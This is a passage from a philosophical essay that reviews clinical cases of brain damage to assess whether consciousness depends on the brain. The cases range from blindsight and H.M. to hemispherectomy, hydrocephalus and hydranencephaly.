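Lesions in the cortex seldom end consciousness, but they can remove part of it. Koch describes a man, A.R., whose stroke left a pea-sized lesion in the right half of his visual cortex. He permanently lost colour vision in the upper left quarter of his field of view and could not read text there, but he still saw brightness, movement and depth normally.

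People who lose colour vision throughout the visual field almost always have damage on both sides of the brain, on the underside towards the back. They say everything looks grey. *Assessing higher-order visual functions* (2025) explains that someone who has lost colour in only one half of the visual field may not notice until an examiner moves a coloured object across the middle of their view and its colour appears as it enters the good half.

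Few patients lose only their colour vision. *Cerebral trauma-induced dyschromatopsia in the left hemifield* cites a survey of 83 people whose brain damage had impaired their colour vision. Of these, 88 percent also had gaps in their visual field and 72 percent could not recognise familiar faces. A patient known as MS, described in *Translucence perception is not dependent on cortical areas critical for processing colour*, had a brain infection at 22 and lost his colour vision, the left half of his visual field and the ability to recognise objects and faces. He can still make out fine detail, and he does better than chance at telling glossy surfaces from matt ones, but he can only guess at colours and textures. Strokes and infections would produce this pattern if they spread through nearby tissue regardless of its function.

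Other patients lose the experience of movement. In May 1980, a neurologist in Munich referred a 43-year-old woman, LM, who had suffered bleeding on both sides of her brain. *The contribution of LM to the neuroscience of movement vision* recounts that people seemed to her to change position so suddenly that she lost track of them. She had great difficulty crossing roads and could hardly shop in a busy supermarket. The neurologist had never heard of such a disorder and suspected it might be partly psychological. Researchers have since described others who see the world as a series of still pictures. *Akinetopsia* (2025) mentions people for whom a liquid appears to freeze like a glacier as they pour it.

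During the First World War, the British neurologist George Riddoch examined soldiers with gunshot wounds to the primary visual cortex, the first area of the cortex to receive most signals from the eyes. According to *Life in stop motion* (2025), the wounds had blinded them, but they could still see movement. LM showed the opposite pattern, seeing objects but not their movement. Together, these cases are close to a double dissociation between seeing objects and seeing movement. However, according to *Area V5*, LM could still see some slow movement, up to about the width of a fist at arm's length each second. Her damage also extended well beyond V5, the area researchers associate most closely with motion.

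Some people with damage to the primary visual cortex say they see nothing in part of their visual field, but can guess what is there far more often than chance. This is called blindsight. The British psychologist Lawrence Weiskrantz gave patients extra keys to press after each guess to report whether they had been aware of anything. *A little history goes a long way* describes these "commentary keys" as one of his main contributions. When a patient guesses well and presses the key for "unaware", the lesion seems to have removed the experience and left some of the visual processing.

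*The nature of blindsight* (2022) sets out a rival interpretation, in which the patient has faint or degraded visual experiences but reports being "unaware" because they are so unlike normal sight. If so, the lesion has weakened visual experience without abolishing it. A small amount of damage would still have caused a large change to mental life, so step (1) stands on either interpretation.

Lesions can also separate abilities in unexpected ways. *More Brain Lesions* (Wilkes, 1980) describes people with pure alexia, who can write but can't read what they have written. Many can still read numbers, so a patient might read "DIX" as the Roman numeral for 509 but not as a syllable. They usually can't name a colour they see either, although they can match colours and say what colour a banana is. Lesions can also impair some kinds of hearing and spare others. A lesion on the left can make someone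 deaf to the sounds of speech, as happened to a composer who went on writing prize-winning music. A lesion on the right can make music sound like a vague noise but leave the other senses normal.

Wilkes concludes that everyday words for describing the mind do not fit these patients. One man looked at a picture of spectacles and called it a bicycle, because he noticed the two circles and the bar between them. Wilkes thinks the question of whether he saw the spectacles has no useful answer. These cases also weaken Descartes's argument that his mind had no parts because he could find none by introspection. We cannot tell by introspection that reading words and naming colours depend on the same connections in the brain, or that an injury can impair either reading words or reading numbers without impairing the other.

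### Memory and character

In 1953 the American surgeon William Scoville removed the inner part of both temporal lobes, including much of the hippocampus, from a 27-year-old man with severe epilepsy. Researchers called him H.M. until he died in 2008, when they disclosed his name, Henry Molaison. After the operation he had fewer seizures and still scored above average on intelligence tests, but he could no longer form lasting memories of what happened to him. He would meet a researcher, talk normally, and have no idea a few minutes later that they had met.

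The psychologist Brenda Milner asked H.M. to trace the outline of a star while watching his hand in a mirror. He improved over three days of practice, though each day he said he had never done it before. So the operation had spared at least one kind of learning. It had also spared many memories from his early life, which suggests that the tissue Scoville removed had helped him form memories but was not the only place that stored them.

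H.M. was clearly conscious throughout. He felt pain, enjoyed jokes and worried about whether he had said something wrong. He once told researchers that "every day is alone in itself". He had lost much of the memory that Locke thought connects a person to the past, but he still had experiences, so a lesion can damage that connection without removing consciousness.

Phineas Gage, an American railway foreman, is the best-known case of a brain injury changing someone's character. In September 1848 an explosion drove an iron bar more than a metre long through his left cheek and out of the top of his head. He was talking within minutes. His doctor, John Harlow, later wrote that Gage had been capable and well balanced but became fitful, rude and unable to keep to a plan, and that his friends said he was "no longer Gage". John Van Horn and colleagues (2012) estimated from a scan of his skull that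 the bar destroyed about 4 percent of his cerebral cortex and damaged about 11 percent of the white matter, the fibres that connect its areas. That is far more tissue than the area in the pons where damage can cause coma.

The historians Malcolm Macmillan and Matthew Lena (2010) found evidence that Gage worked for years after his injury, although many textbooks say he was never able to hold down a job again. He worked in a stable in New Hampshire and then spent about seven years in Chile driving stagecoaches on a regular route, which meant controlling several horses at once, keeping to a timetable and dealing with passengers in a foreign language. Macmillan and Lena think he recovered much of his ability to behave socially, perhaps because the job gave his days a fixed structure. Harlow had little contact with him after the first year, and published his account of the change only in 1868,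 eight years after Gage died. So the case supports the claim that brain damage can change a personality, but it is weak evidence of how deep the change was or how long it lasted.

### Living bodies without a working brain

Doctors in many countries diagnose brain death when the whole brain, including the brainstem, has permanently stopped working. The patient can't breathe without a ventilator, but the heart has its own pacemaker and can keep beating. Doctors once learned from most textbooks that the heart would stop within days whatever they did.

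The neurologist Alan Shewmon challenged this in 1998. He collected about 175 cases in which the heart kept beating for at least a week after brain death. Of the 56 cases he had enough detail on, about half lasted more than a month and four lasted more than a year. The longest-surviving patient, known as T.K., contracted meningitis at four. His body lived for about 20 years afterwards, growing, healing wounds and fighting off infections. At autopsy, pathologists found a shrunken, calcified brain with no recognisable nerve cells.

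T.K.'s toes and heart worked and his spinal cord was alive, but for two decades nobody recorded a sign that he was conscious. His brain was destroyed and his body spared, and a clearer case of this would be hard to find. It suggests that a living body is not sufficient for consciousness. It doesn't show that the body contributes nothing, because someone who holds that consciousness takes place throughout the body can still say that it needs the brain and the body together. The inference also relies on the usual link between experience and behaviour, since such a body can't tell us whether it feels anything.

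Another of Shewmon's cases shows why the accuracy of the diagnosis matters. Doctors in California declared Jahi McMath, a 13-year-old girl, brain dead in December 2013. Her family kept her on a ventilator until she died in 2018. After visiting her and studying videos in which she seemed to move when her relatives asked her to, Shewmon concluded that she had sometimes been minimally conscious. Many neurologists disagreed. A scan had shown that large parts of her brain, unlike T.K.'s, were still intact, so even if Shewmon was right, her case would not show consciousness without a working brain.

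### Injured bodies with a spared brain

Amputation does change people's mental lives. Beth Darnall and colleagues (2005) interviewed 914 American amputees and found that about 29 percent had significant symptoms of depression. But depression after a loss doesn't show that part of the mind was in what was lost, since people can also become depressed after losing a job or a house. Amputation may lead to depression in a similar way, through pain, lost independence and worry about the future. It doesn't normally remove a kind of experience, such as seeing colour or movement, or an ability such as recognising faces.

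A complete spinal cord injury cuts off much more of the body than any amputation. Doctors classify an injury as complete when the person has no movement or sensation below it, including around the anus (*Cognitive and Emotional Empathy in Individuals with Spinal Cord Injury*). If the injury is at the top of the neck, this loss affects almost everything below the head, and the person usually needs a ventilator. The American actor Christopher Reeve broke the top two bones of his neck in a riding accident in 1995, and afterwards directed films and wrote a memoir. *Synchrony in neural and visceral systems* (2026) proposes that rhythms in the internal organs form part of the basis of consciousness. It still accepts that people with such injuries remain fully aware, but suggests that the content of their experience changes.

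Even the highest spinal cord injury leaves the brain with some connections to the body. The vagus nerve carries signals from the heart, lungs and gut to the brainstem without passing through the cord, and the blood still brings hormones. A few people also report pain in parts of the body they can no longer move or feel. These injuries therefore show that consciousness doesn't need the cord's connections to the body, but it could still need the body in other ways.

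People with locked-in syndrome are conscious but can't move or speak. Many can still blink and move their eyes up and down, and they communicate that way. The French journalist Jean-Dominique Bauby dictated a book by blinking one eyelid. Yoshiki, Morimoto and Urayama (2023), in *Understanding the Psychological Well-being of Patients With Locked-in Syndrome*, locate the lesions responsible in the front part of the pons and midbrain, which contains the fibres that carry commands to the muscles. These patients do have brain damage, but its main effect is to disconnect the brain from the muscles. A lesion a centimetre or two further back can cause coma.

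Many locked-in patients report that they are happy. *Residual Cognitive Capacities in Patients With Cognitive Motor Dissociation* summarises a survey of 65 of them, in which 72 percent said they were happy and 82 percent were satisfied with their personal relationships. Only 21 percent spent most of the day on activities they thought important. Fifty-eight percent did not want doctors to revive them if their hearts stopped, and 7 percent wished for euthanasia. *Quality of life in patients with locked-in syndrome* (Rousseau, Baumstarck and colleagues, 2015) followed 39 patients from 2007 to 2013, and nearly three quarters reported that their quality of life had stayed the same or improved. Their initial disability did not predict how they felt six years later. Unhappy patients may have been less likely to answer, or to live long enough to answer twice, so the true proportions of patients who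 are happy or whose quality of life held steady could be lower. But a patient has to be conscious and have a view of their own life to give any of these answers.

### Whether cord injury dulls emotion

In 1884 the American psychologist William James proposed that an emotion is the feeling of changes in the body, so that a frightened person who could not feel a racing heart or trembling limbs would have little fear left. His theory implies that a broken neck would change a person's emotions, whereas one might expect them to survive unchanged if consciousness depended only on the brain. The physiologist Walter Cannon objected that removing part of the nervous system that drives these bodily changes did not reduce emotional behaviour in animals. His result did not show whether the animals felt less emotion, as James's theory would predict.

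George Hohmann, a psychologist who had a spinal cord injury himself, tested James's idea by interviewing 25 men with injuries at different levels. In 1966 he reported that most of them felt less anger, fear and sexual excitement than before, and that the loss was greatest in those with the highest injuries. One man said he still shouted and swore when he saw an injustice, but that it was "a mental kind of anger". Most of the men also said they had become more sentimental and cried more easily.

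Hohmann had no comparison group, and he asked the men to remember how they had felt years before. They had also grown older and, in many cases, spent a long time in hospital. Kathleen Chwalisz and colleagues (1988) compared people with spinal cord injuries to wheelchair users with other disabilities and to people with no disability. Those with cord injuries still reported intense emotions, and some said their fear had grown stronger since the injury. Bob Bermond and colleagues (1991) questioned 37 patients, most of whom said their emotions were as strong as before or stronger.

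Later research has not settled the matter. *The role of arousal and motivation in emotional conflict resolution* (2022) concludes that spinal cord injury markedly reduces emotional experience, and cites findings that people with injuries in the neck report less anxiety and less intense emotion than healthy people. *Contribution of Interoceptive Information to Emotional Processing* (Lucci, Sablone and Nista, 2016) discusses a study in which people with complete injuries had trouble judging their own reactions to frightening and angry scenes but recognised emotions in other people's faces normally. *Breathing-driven prefrontal oscillations regulate maintenance of conditioned-fear evoked freezing independently of initiation*, however, describes the results in patients as mixed and counts the lack of clear evidence as a key weakness of James's theory.

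Losing sensation from the body probably dulls some emotions in some people. That would be a modest exception to a strict reading of step (1). Nobody in these studies lost fear the way LM lost the ability to see movement. We also can't tell from the dulling whether bodily sensations are part of an emotion or just help to cause it.

Cord injuries may affect thinking too. According to the 2022 review, 60 percent of people with cord injuries have some cognitive impairment, with problems in attention, concentration and reasoning. This impairment could arise without any thinking taking place in the cord. An accident that breaks the neck can easily injure the brain as well, and injuries high in the cord disturb the control of blood pressure, which can reduce the brain's blood supply.

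### What the missing part was doing

In *Gadgets and understanding the brain*, an interview recorded in 2006, the British psychologist Gregory criticised neurologists for concluding, when they removed a piece of brain and saw a new symptom, that the piece had been preventing it. A radio may howl when a part is taken out, but that doesn't mean the part was a howl suppressor. The remaining parts now form a different machine, and each behaves differently because its surroundings have changed.

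Gregory argued that you can't work out what a part of the brain does just by removing it, because you also need to know how the brain works as a whole. He still accepted that statements such as "vision is here" are very broadly correct, and he didn't think that functions are spread evenly through the brain.

The philosopher Barbara Von Eckardt was more hopeful. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Neuroscience*, she divided the inference into two stages. The neurologist first argues that the patient's odd behaviour results from the failure of one component of an ability, such as planning the movements of speech, and then uses the site of the damage to work out where that component normally operates. The first stage needs a theory of how the ability works, and the failure of that component has to explain the symptoms better than any available alternative.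 Neurologists rarely have as complete a theory as an engineer with a radio's circuit diagram, who would see that removing a capacitor had let one part of the radio feed back into another and would not infer that the radio had lost a howl suppressor.

Brain damage can also affect distant tissue. The neurologist Constantin von Monakow introduced the term "diaschisis" in the early twentieth century for a loss of function in a healthy area that has lost its input from a damaged one. After a stroke in one half of the cerebrum, for example, scans often show reduced activity in the opposite half of the cerebellum, which the stroke did not damage. A symptom that appears right after a lesion may therefore come from a distant area, and may fade as that area recovers.

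Timothy Otchy and colleagues (2015) demonstrated this in zebra finches. When they briefly silenced one area of a bird's brain, they badly disrupted its song. When they permanently destroyed the same area, the song was disrupted at first but soon recovered. The area was evidently not necessary for singing, and the sudden loss of its signals had probably disrupted other areas that were necessary. Something similar may happen after brainstem injuries. Grady and colleagues note that some animals with cuts through the midbrain gradually regained waking patterns of brain activity over the following month, and compare this with what happens to patients who survive strokes that cause coma.

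The same tissue can also do different jobs in different people. Roy Hamilton and colleagues (2000) described a woman, blind from birth, who read Braille fluently until strokes damaged the visual cortex on both sides of her brain. Afterwards she could still feel the dots but could no longer read them. An area that normally serves sight had apparently become necessary for her to read by touch, so a map of brain function based on sighted patients would have been wrong for her.

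A part can also be necessary for a function that happens elsewhere. Cutting both optic nerves makes a person blind, but few people would infer that visual experience takes place in the nerves. Losing both eyes raises the same issue for step (1), because it removes a great deal of experience without injuring the cerebrum.

Visual experience can occur without working eyes, given the right activity in the brain. Many people who go blind in adulthood still dream in pictures. In the 1960s Giles Brindley and Walpole Lewin implanted electrodes over the visual cortex of a 52-year-old blind woman, and when they switched on the current she saw small spots of light. Damage to the cortex sometimes removes more than damage to the eyes does. The neurologist Oliver Sacks described a painter who lost colour vision after a car accident and said he could no longer imagine colours or dream in them. Other people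 with similar damage can still imagine colours, so even the painter's brain damage may have removed only one route to the experience of colour.

The case for locating an experience in a particular area is stronger when several kinds of evidence agree. Koch's best example is an area on the underside of the right temporal lobe. It responds more to faces than to other objects, and destroying it can leave people unable to recognise faces. When surgeons passed a current through it in patients who were awake, familiar faces seemed to change. One patient said his neurologist's nose had sagged and moved to the left. The loss after damage could mean that the area only switches the experience on, but that would not easily explain why stimulating it changed the shape of one particular thing the patient saw. But the current may have spread to connected areas, so the experience could have involved much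 more of the brain than the tissue under the electrode.

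## How much of the brain can be missing

A much smaller brain lesion than Phineas Gage's can cause a coma, so size can't be all that matters, though it could still matter a great deal. In 1929 the American psychologist Karl Lashley reported that the more of a rat's cortex he destroyed, the more mistakes the rat made in a maze, and that the location of the damage hardly mattered. He called this principle mass action. But rats find their way through mazes by sight, smell and touch, and a large lesion is likely to impair more of these senses than a small one. Lashley's rats might therefore have done worse after large lesions even if each area of the cortex had its own function.

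Some people who lack a large part of the brain are still conscious, and a few writers have concluded from this that the mind doesn't depend on the brain.

### Living with one hemisphere

In a hemispherectomy, surgeons remove one half of the cerebrum. They mostly do this for children with severe epilepsy that starts in that half and doesn't respond to drugs. In a hemispherotomy, they disconnect the diseased half, or much of it, and leave it in the skull with its blood supply. The disconnected half can no longer affect what the patient says or does, even if it has experiences of its own.

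Patients usually lose sight and have a weak arm and leg on the side opposite the missing half of the brain. But they are awake and respond to other people, and those who can talk describe what they see and feel.

*The Cognitive Outcome of Hemispherectomy in 71 Children* (Pulsifer, Brandt and colleagues, 2004) covers patients who had surgery at Johns Hopkins Hospital between 1968 and 1997. In almost all of them, surgeons had removed the cortex from one half of the brain and left the structures beneath it. The patients were seven years old on average at surgery, and the researchers tested them about five years later. By then 65 percent had no seizures. Their IQs were mostly well below the population average of 100, but among the 53 patients who had also been tested before surgery, the average had changed little.

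| Cause of the epilepsy | Patients tested before and after surgery | Mean IQ before | Mean IQ after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rasmussen's encephalitis, an inflammation that gradually destroys one half of the cerebrum | 31 | 80.5 | 75.7 |
| Cortical dysplasia, in which the cortex forms abnormally before birth | 15 | 40.6 | 40.1 |
| Strokes or malformed blood vessels | 7 | 72.7 | 78.7 |

Some individual scores changed by much more than these averages. Eleven of the 53 patients lost 15 points or more, and eight gained at least 15. Pulsifer and colleagues also asked patients to rate their happiness from 0 to 10 by pointing to drawings of faces. Of the 41 who could do so, 20 chose 10 and none chose below 5. They complained most often about physical difficulties, such as not being able to ride a bicycle or use scissors easily.

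Some patients do much better than these averages. *Intrinsic Functional Connectivity of the Brain in Adults* (Kliemann, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) describes six adults who had surgery between the ages of three months and 11 years. They scored between 91 and 118 on a verbal scale with an average of 100, and between 72 and 95 on a visual reasoning scale. The researchers had looked for people who were functioning well, so their scores show what is possible with one hemisphere, not what is typical.

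Michael Granovetter and colleagues (2022) tested whether one half of the brain is enough to recognise both words and faces. In most people the left half is better at words and the right half at faces. According to the National Eye Institute's *Word and face recognition can be adequately supported with half a brain* (2022), people who had lost one half in childhood were right more than 80 percent of the time when they compared pairs of words or pairs of faces. They did less well than people with both halves, but had clearly kept both abilities.

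Other patients remain severely disabled. In the group described in *Modified Vertical Parasagittal Sub-Insular Hemispherotomy*, six patients (26 percent) had cognitive impairments too serious for them to take part in ordinary social life. The rest could attend a normal school or one adapted to their physical disability, and two had finished university and could drive.

Bauer, Gauvry and colleagues (2026), in *Default-mode network activity is retained in the isolated hemisphere*, give IQ scores for 22 people who had hemispherotomies in Bonn. The scores range from 47 to 102, with a median of 77. The number of connected hemispheres can't explain these differences, because surgeons had disconnected one whole hemisphere in every patient.

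The size of the original lesion doesn't explain the range either. The woman with the highest IQ, 102, had a lesion of 659 cubic centimetres, while another woman had a lesion of 256 cubic centimetres and an IQ of 56. Across all 22 patients, the correlation between lesion volume and IQ works out at about −0.04, which means there was almost no linear relationship between them. But these lesions were in the half of the brain that the surgeons disconnected, so their volume mostly reflects how much of that half the disease had already damaged, not how healthy the other half was.

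The IQ scores show that a patient with one hemisphere can follow instructions, remember a question and reason about it, which makes it very hard to doubt that the patient is conscious. But they don't measure consciousness, since someone with an IQ of 47 can feel pain and see red just as someone with an IQ of 102 can.

### Earlier disease and age at surgery

The half of the cerebrum that these patients lost was already unhealthy. A half that causes seizures every day may do little useful work and may also disrupt the other half. This may be why so many scores hardly changed after surgery.

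Pulsifer and colleagues found that the underlying disease predicted the children's outcomes better than anything else they examined. Children with cortical dysplasia had an average IQ of 37 at follow-up, compared with 73 for those with Rasmussen's encephalitis, although both groups had lost the cortex of one half of the brain. The researchers suggest that dysplasia may also have affected the remaining half. Seizures had also begun before the first birthday in 24 of the 27 children with dysplasia, which left little time for normal development.

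The effect of age is harder to assess. A young child's brain can reorganise more easily than an adult's, and the best evidence of this is the recovery of language. *Language after Hemispherotomy in Rasmussen Syndrome* (Varadkar and Tisdall, 2016) summarises a French study of six children who had their left hemisphere surgically disconnected between the ages of four and eight. Four of the children had lost some language before the operation. Over the next three to eight years, their understanding of speech rose to the normal range, although they still had trouble judging grammar and repeating words. An adult who lost the whole left hemisphere would be very unlikely to recover so well.

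If the right hemisphere takes over speech, it may have less capacity left for the visual and spatial tasks it usually handles, an effect known as crowding. Bisten, Grün and colleagues (2025), in *Structural White Matter Correlates of the Crowding Effect*, counted hemispherotomy patients as having crowding if their verbal IQ was at least 10 points above their non-verbal IQ. Those patients had a median verbal IQ of 85.5 and a median non-verbal IQ of 64.5. Among patients who relied on the right hemisphere, those with crowding had signs of denser or better-aligned fibres in a tract that connects areas used for language. Some patients who relied on the left hemisphere had the same gap in scores but not the difference in that tract, so crowding out by language is unlikely to explain every case.

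However, *Characterizing cognitive and neuropsychological outcomes following pediatric hemispherectomy* reports that neither the age at which seizures began nor the age at surgery predicted how patients fared, though losing the left hemisphere made language disorders more likely. In Bonn, a man operated on at 33 and another operated on at age one both scored 79. The length of the illness may matter more than age. *Peri-Insular Hemispherotomy* cites a study of 25 children under three in which a longer wait between the first seizure and surgery predicted worse cognition.

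Masi (2023), in *An evidence-based critical review of the mind-brain identity theory*, says that hemispherectomy is as safe and effective in adults as in early childhood, and takes this as a reason to doubt that early plasticity explains the good outcomes. But adults who have this operation have usually been ill since childhood. *Hemispherectomy in adults and adolescents* reviews 47 patients who were over 16 at surgery, 41 of whom had suffered the original brain injury before age 10. In those patients, the healthy half of the brain therefore had years to take over before the surgeon removed the other half.

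A Danish man is a better test case because he was healthy until he had a stroke at 39. Fisher, Albrechtsen and colleagues (2022), in *Case Report*, describe how his brain swelled, he became barely responsive, and surgeons opened his skull to relieve the pressure. He survived with almost no right hemisphere. Three years later he went back to part-time work as a graphic designer. At 45 he was fully alert, spoke fluently and scored 26 out of 30 on a general test of cognition. He couldn't see to his left, and he did badly at recognising objects in incomplete pictures, a task that normally relies heavily on the right hemisphere.

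He kept his language because he kept his left hemisphere. In 1966 the American psychologist Aaron Smith described a 47-year-old man who had his left hemisphere removed because of a tumour. Afterwards the man could say little except swear words and a few short phrases, but he could sing familiar songs, and his understanding of speech gradually improved. So an adult can remain conscious after losing either hemisphere, but the effects on mental life are very different.

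### People without a cerebellum

Frederico Azevedo and colleagues (2009) estimated that an adult human brain has about 86 billion neurons, about 69 billion of them in the cerebellum and 16 billion in the cerebral cortex. The cerebellum's neurons are mostly tiny, so it makes up only about a tenth of the brain's mass. If consciousness depended on having a large number of neurons, losing the cerebellum should severely impair it.

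In 2015 Feng Yu and colleagues described a 24-year-old woman who had gone to a Chinese hospital because of dizziness and nausea. She said she had never been able to walk steadily. Her mother said she had not walked on her own until she was seven or spoken clearly until she was six. A scan showed fluid where the cerebellum should have been. She slurred her words slightly and moved clumsily, but she could describe her symptoms to the doctors. She was married and had a daughter.

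The cerebellum she lacked is still important. *Small but Mighty* calls it a "neuromyth" that people can lack a cerebellum and have normal movement and thought. People in every well-studied case had problems with both, such as late walking, slurred speech, delayed language or poor results at school. *Cerebellar Agenesis and Bilateral Polimicrogyria* adds that small remnants of the cerebellum are usually present, and that many people with the condition die early, so there is little consistent information about how survivors behave. The mildest cases may also go undiagnosed, because people who seem healthy rarely have brain scans.

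Adults with extensive damage to the cerebellum also stay conscious. This matters because someone born without a cerebellum might have developed other ways of doing its work, which an adult who lost it suddenly would not have. In 1998 Jeremy Schmahmann and Janet Sherman described 20 patients with diseases of the cerebellum. Many had trouble with planning, language and spatial tasks, and some had become emotionally flat or behaved inappropriately, but the patients could still see, hear and feel pain.

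Christof Koch thinks the explanation is the cerebellum's wiring. The cerebellum contains many similar circuits that work in parallel, and signals mostly pass through each of them in one direction, whereas areas of the cortex constantly send signals back and forth to one another. Koch and others suspect that consciousness requires this kind of two-way exchange. That is still a hypothesis, and the cerebellum differs from the cortex in other ways that could matter more. Whatever the explanation, most of the brain's neurons are not necessary for consciousness.

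### Brains full of fluid

The brain contains connected cavities called ventricles, which produce and hold a clear fluid. In hydrocephalus, too much of this fluid builds up, and the ventricles swell and press the surrounding tissue against the skull. Doctors usually treat it with a shunt, a thin tube that drains the fluid to another part of the body.

The British paediatrician John Lorber became famous for claiming that some people with hydrocephalus had almost no brain and normal minds. Roger Lewin reported on his work in a 1980 *Science* article, *Is Your Brain Really Necessary?* Lorber had collected more than 600 scans. In the most severe group, less than a tenth of the total, fluid filled about 95 percent of the space inside the skull. Many of these patients were profoundly disabled, but Lorber said half had IQs above 100. His most striking case was a mathematics student at the University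 of Sheffield with a first-class degree and an IQ of 126. Lorber estimated that the layer of tissue between the student's ventricles and the surface of his brain was only about a millimetre thick, compared with several centimetres in most people.

Other specialists thought Lorber was exaggerating, and he doesn't seem to have published the student's scans in enough detail for anyone to check. In 2007 Lionel Feuillet and colleagues described a better-documented case, a 44-year-old French civil servant, married with two children, who went to hospital because his left leg had been weak for two weeks. He had been given a shunt as a baby. Scans showed enormous ventricles with only a thin layer of tissue around them. His IQ was 75, with a verbal score of 84 and a non-verbal score of 70. The weakness went away after doctors treated the build-up of fluid.

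A thin layer of tissue can contain more brain than it appears to. Suppose a brain is a ball with a radius of 7 centimetres, which gives it a volume of about 1,440 cubic centimetres, close to that of a real brain. If fluid fills everything except an outer layer 1 centimetre thick, the fraction of the volume that is still tissue is

1 − (6/7)³ ≈ 0.37.

In a scan through the middle of the ball, however, tissue takes up only 1 − (6/7)² ≈ 0.27 of the picture. The brain therefore looks about three-quarters empty even though more than a third of it is there. A real brain isn't a ball, and it also has a brainstem and cerebellum, but the same effect makes the loss of tissue in hydrocephalus look greater on scans than it is.

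We also need to know whether the missing tissue has died or just changed shape. Brain tissue is mostly water and can't be squeezed into a much smaller space, but slow pressure can stretch it into a thinner, wider sheet. In babies the skull can expand too, because its bones have not yet joined. After a shunt drains the fluid, the layer of tissue often gets thicker again, which suggests that some of it was displaced rather than destroyed. But long-lasting pressure does kill tissue, especially the fibres that connect distant areas, so many patients probably have both displaced and lost tissue.

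Displacement could account for much of what Feuillet and colleagues saw, but not for a normal mind in a layer one millimetre thick. In the imaginary ball, such a layer would have a volume of about 60 cubic centimetres, while a normal cortex alone has several hundred. If Lorber measured correctly, the student had lost most of his cortex. But the scanners of the 1970s produced blurred images in thick slices and were particularly poor at showing a thin layer of tissue right next to bone. An error of a few millimetres would matter a great deal, because a layer of five millimetres would hold almost five times as much tissue.

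Even a good modern scan of this kind can only show where there is tissue and roughly how much, not how many neurons there are or whether their connections are intact. Kliemann and colleagues mention the French patient as a case of good cognition in a very unusual brain, but note that nobody had measured how the areas of his brain worked together. His case shows that a person can be conscious with a badly distorted brain, but not that he had hardly any neurons.

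### Children with little or no cortex

In hydranencephaly, most or all of both cerebral hemispheres is missing at birth, usually because they lost their blood supply in the womb. Fluid fills the space, but the brainstem, the cerebellum and often part of the thalamus survive. A light held against the child's head can make the whole skull glow. Most of these children die within a year, but some live for decades.

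Doctors have traditionally assumed that children with no cortex, or almost none, are in a permanent vegetative state. Alan Shewmon, the neurologist who studied long survival after brain death, challenged this in 1999 with Gregory Holmes and Paul Byrne. They described four such children, aged 5 to 17, who could tell familiar people and places from unfamiliar ones, had favourite pieces of music, and learned to associate one thing with another. One boy was fascinated by his reflection in a mirror, though nobody could tell whether he knew it was his own, according to Scientific American's *Self-Awareness with a Simple Brain*. Scientific American's *Does Self-Awareness Require a Complex Brain?* reports that some of the children moved towards things they wanted.

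The Swedish neuroscientist Björn Merker joined an internet group for parents of children with hydranencephaly and spent a week at Disney World with five of the families. In a 2007 article, he reported that the children were alert as well as awake, and that they smiled and laughed when they were enjoying themselves and fussed or cried when they were not. Merker argued that the upper brainstem can support a basic kind of consciousness by combining information about the world, the body and what the animal needs. He also pointed to experiments on rats that had lost their cortex soon after birth but still played, mated and looked after their young.

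Remnants of cortex might explain what some of the children can do. Hydranencephaly often leaves such remnants, particularly towards the back of the brain, where the cortex normally handles vision. Merker replied that the children's abilities don't match the cortex they have left. They tend to hear better than they see, although the cortex that normally handles hearing is usually missing. This makes it less likely that the remnants are responsible for everything the children do, but a small piece of cortex could still contribute in ways that are hard to detect.

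The harder dispute is whether the behaviour shows consciousness at all. Circuits in the brainstem can produce smiling, crying and turning towards a sound, and patients in a vegetative state sometimes do all three. Parents who spend years caring for a child may also see meaning in movements that a stranger would find ambiguous. Recognising particular people and preferring certain music are harder to explain as reflexes, because these responses depend on what the child has learned. But people can learn some things without being aware of them, so even this evidence isn't conclusive. The children also can't speak, so they can't tell anyone what they feel.

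Shewmon and colleagues thought the traditional view might be self-fulfilling. If doctors tell parents that their baby will never be aware of anything, the child may get less stimulation and poorer medical care, and so may never develop the abilities that would prove the doctors wrong. This could explain why such children seldom seem conscious, but it isn't evidence that more of them would be conscious with better care and more stimulation.

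Some of these children can do much more than most adults whose cortex has been destroyed. Shewmon and colleagues suggested that when the cortex is missing from the start, the brainstem and nearby structures develop abilities they would not normally have. If so, the children don't show that an ordinary adult's brainstem could be conscious by itself. But they are evidence against confidently claiming that consciousness is impossible without a cortex, and against assuming that the brainstem is only a switch.

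### Patient R

Roger, whom researchers call Patient R, lost much less of his brain, but the damage was in places that many neuroscientists thought were essential for self-awareness. Self-awareness is more than consciousness as defined here, because it includes knowing that one exists and has experiences. A viral infection in 1980 destroyed about 90 percent of his insula, a fold of cortex deep in the side of the brain that receives signals from inside the body. It also destroyed 99 percent of his anterior cingulate cortex and most of his medial prefrontal cortex, which are near the front of the brain, close to where its two halves meet.

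Carissa Philippi, David Rudrauf and colleagues (2012) tested him when he was 57. According to Scientific American, one of them pretended to wipe Roger's nose with a tissue and secretly left a black mark on it. When Roger looked in a mirror 15 minutes later, he immediately rubbed off the mark and wondered how it got there. He nearly always recognised himself in photographs, though he sometimes had trouble when the picture showed only his face, without hair or clothes. Like most people, he was more ticklish when someone else tickled him than when he tickled himself. He could also tell whether he or a computer program was controlling a box on a screen.

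Roger couldn't taste or smell, remembered little of the ten years before his illness, and had great difficulty forming new memories. But he knew who he was. Philippi and colleagues concluded that self-awareness must rely on many areas across the brain, including some outside the cortex.

The tests show that a person can be self-aware without most of this tissue, so theories that make any of these areas indispensable are hard to defend unless the remnants are enough. Roger's remaining tissue may have helped him, since a tenth of the insula still contains a fair number of neurons and other areas had had about three decades to take over. The destroyed areas may therefore still contribute to self-awareness in a healthy brain.

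### Whether these cases refute dependence on the brain

Masi uses several of these cases to argue against the view that the brain produces consciousness. Masi accepts that each case, taken separately, could be reconciled with that view, but thinks that together they fit equally well with the idea that consciousness is fundamental. A narrower question is whether the cases refute step (2), the claim that consciousness depends on the brain.

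Cases of missing brain tissue would refute the claim that consciousness depends on the brain if it meant that consciousness needs every part of the brain, or that each loss of tissue takes away a proportionate amount of mind. But consciousness can depend on the brain without depending on all of it. Similarly, many airliners have two engines and can fly on either one, but they need at least one to keep flying. Patients can remain conscious after losing either hemisphere, but adults who lose nearly all of the cortex on both sides typically remain in a vegetative state.

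Everyone in these cases had at least part of a brain. The patients with one hemisphere had a working brainstem and thalamus, the Chinese woman had a whole cerebrum, and the children with hydranencephaly had at least a brainstem. Only a person who was conscious with no working brain tissue would refute the mind's dependence on the brain. The boy T.K., whose body lived for two decades after meningitis destroyed his brain, came closest to having none, and nobody recorded any sign that he was conscious.

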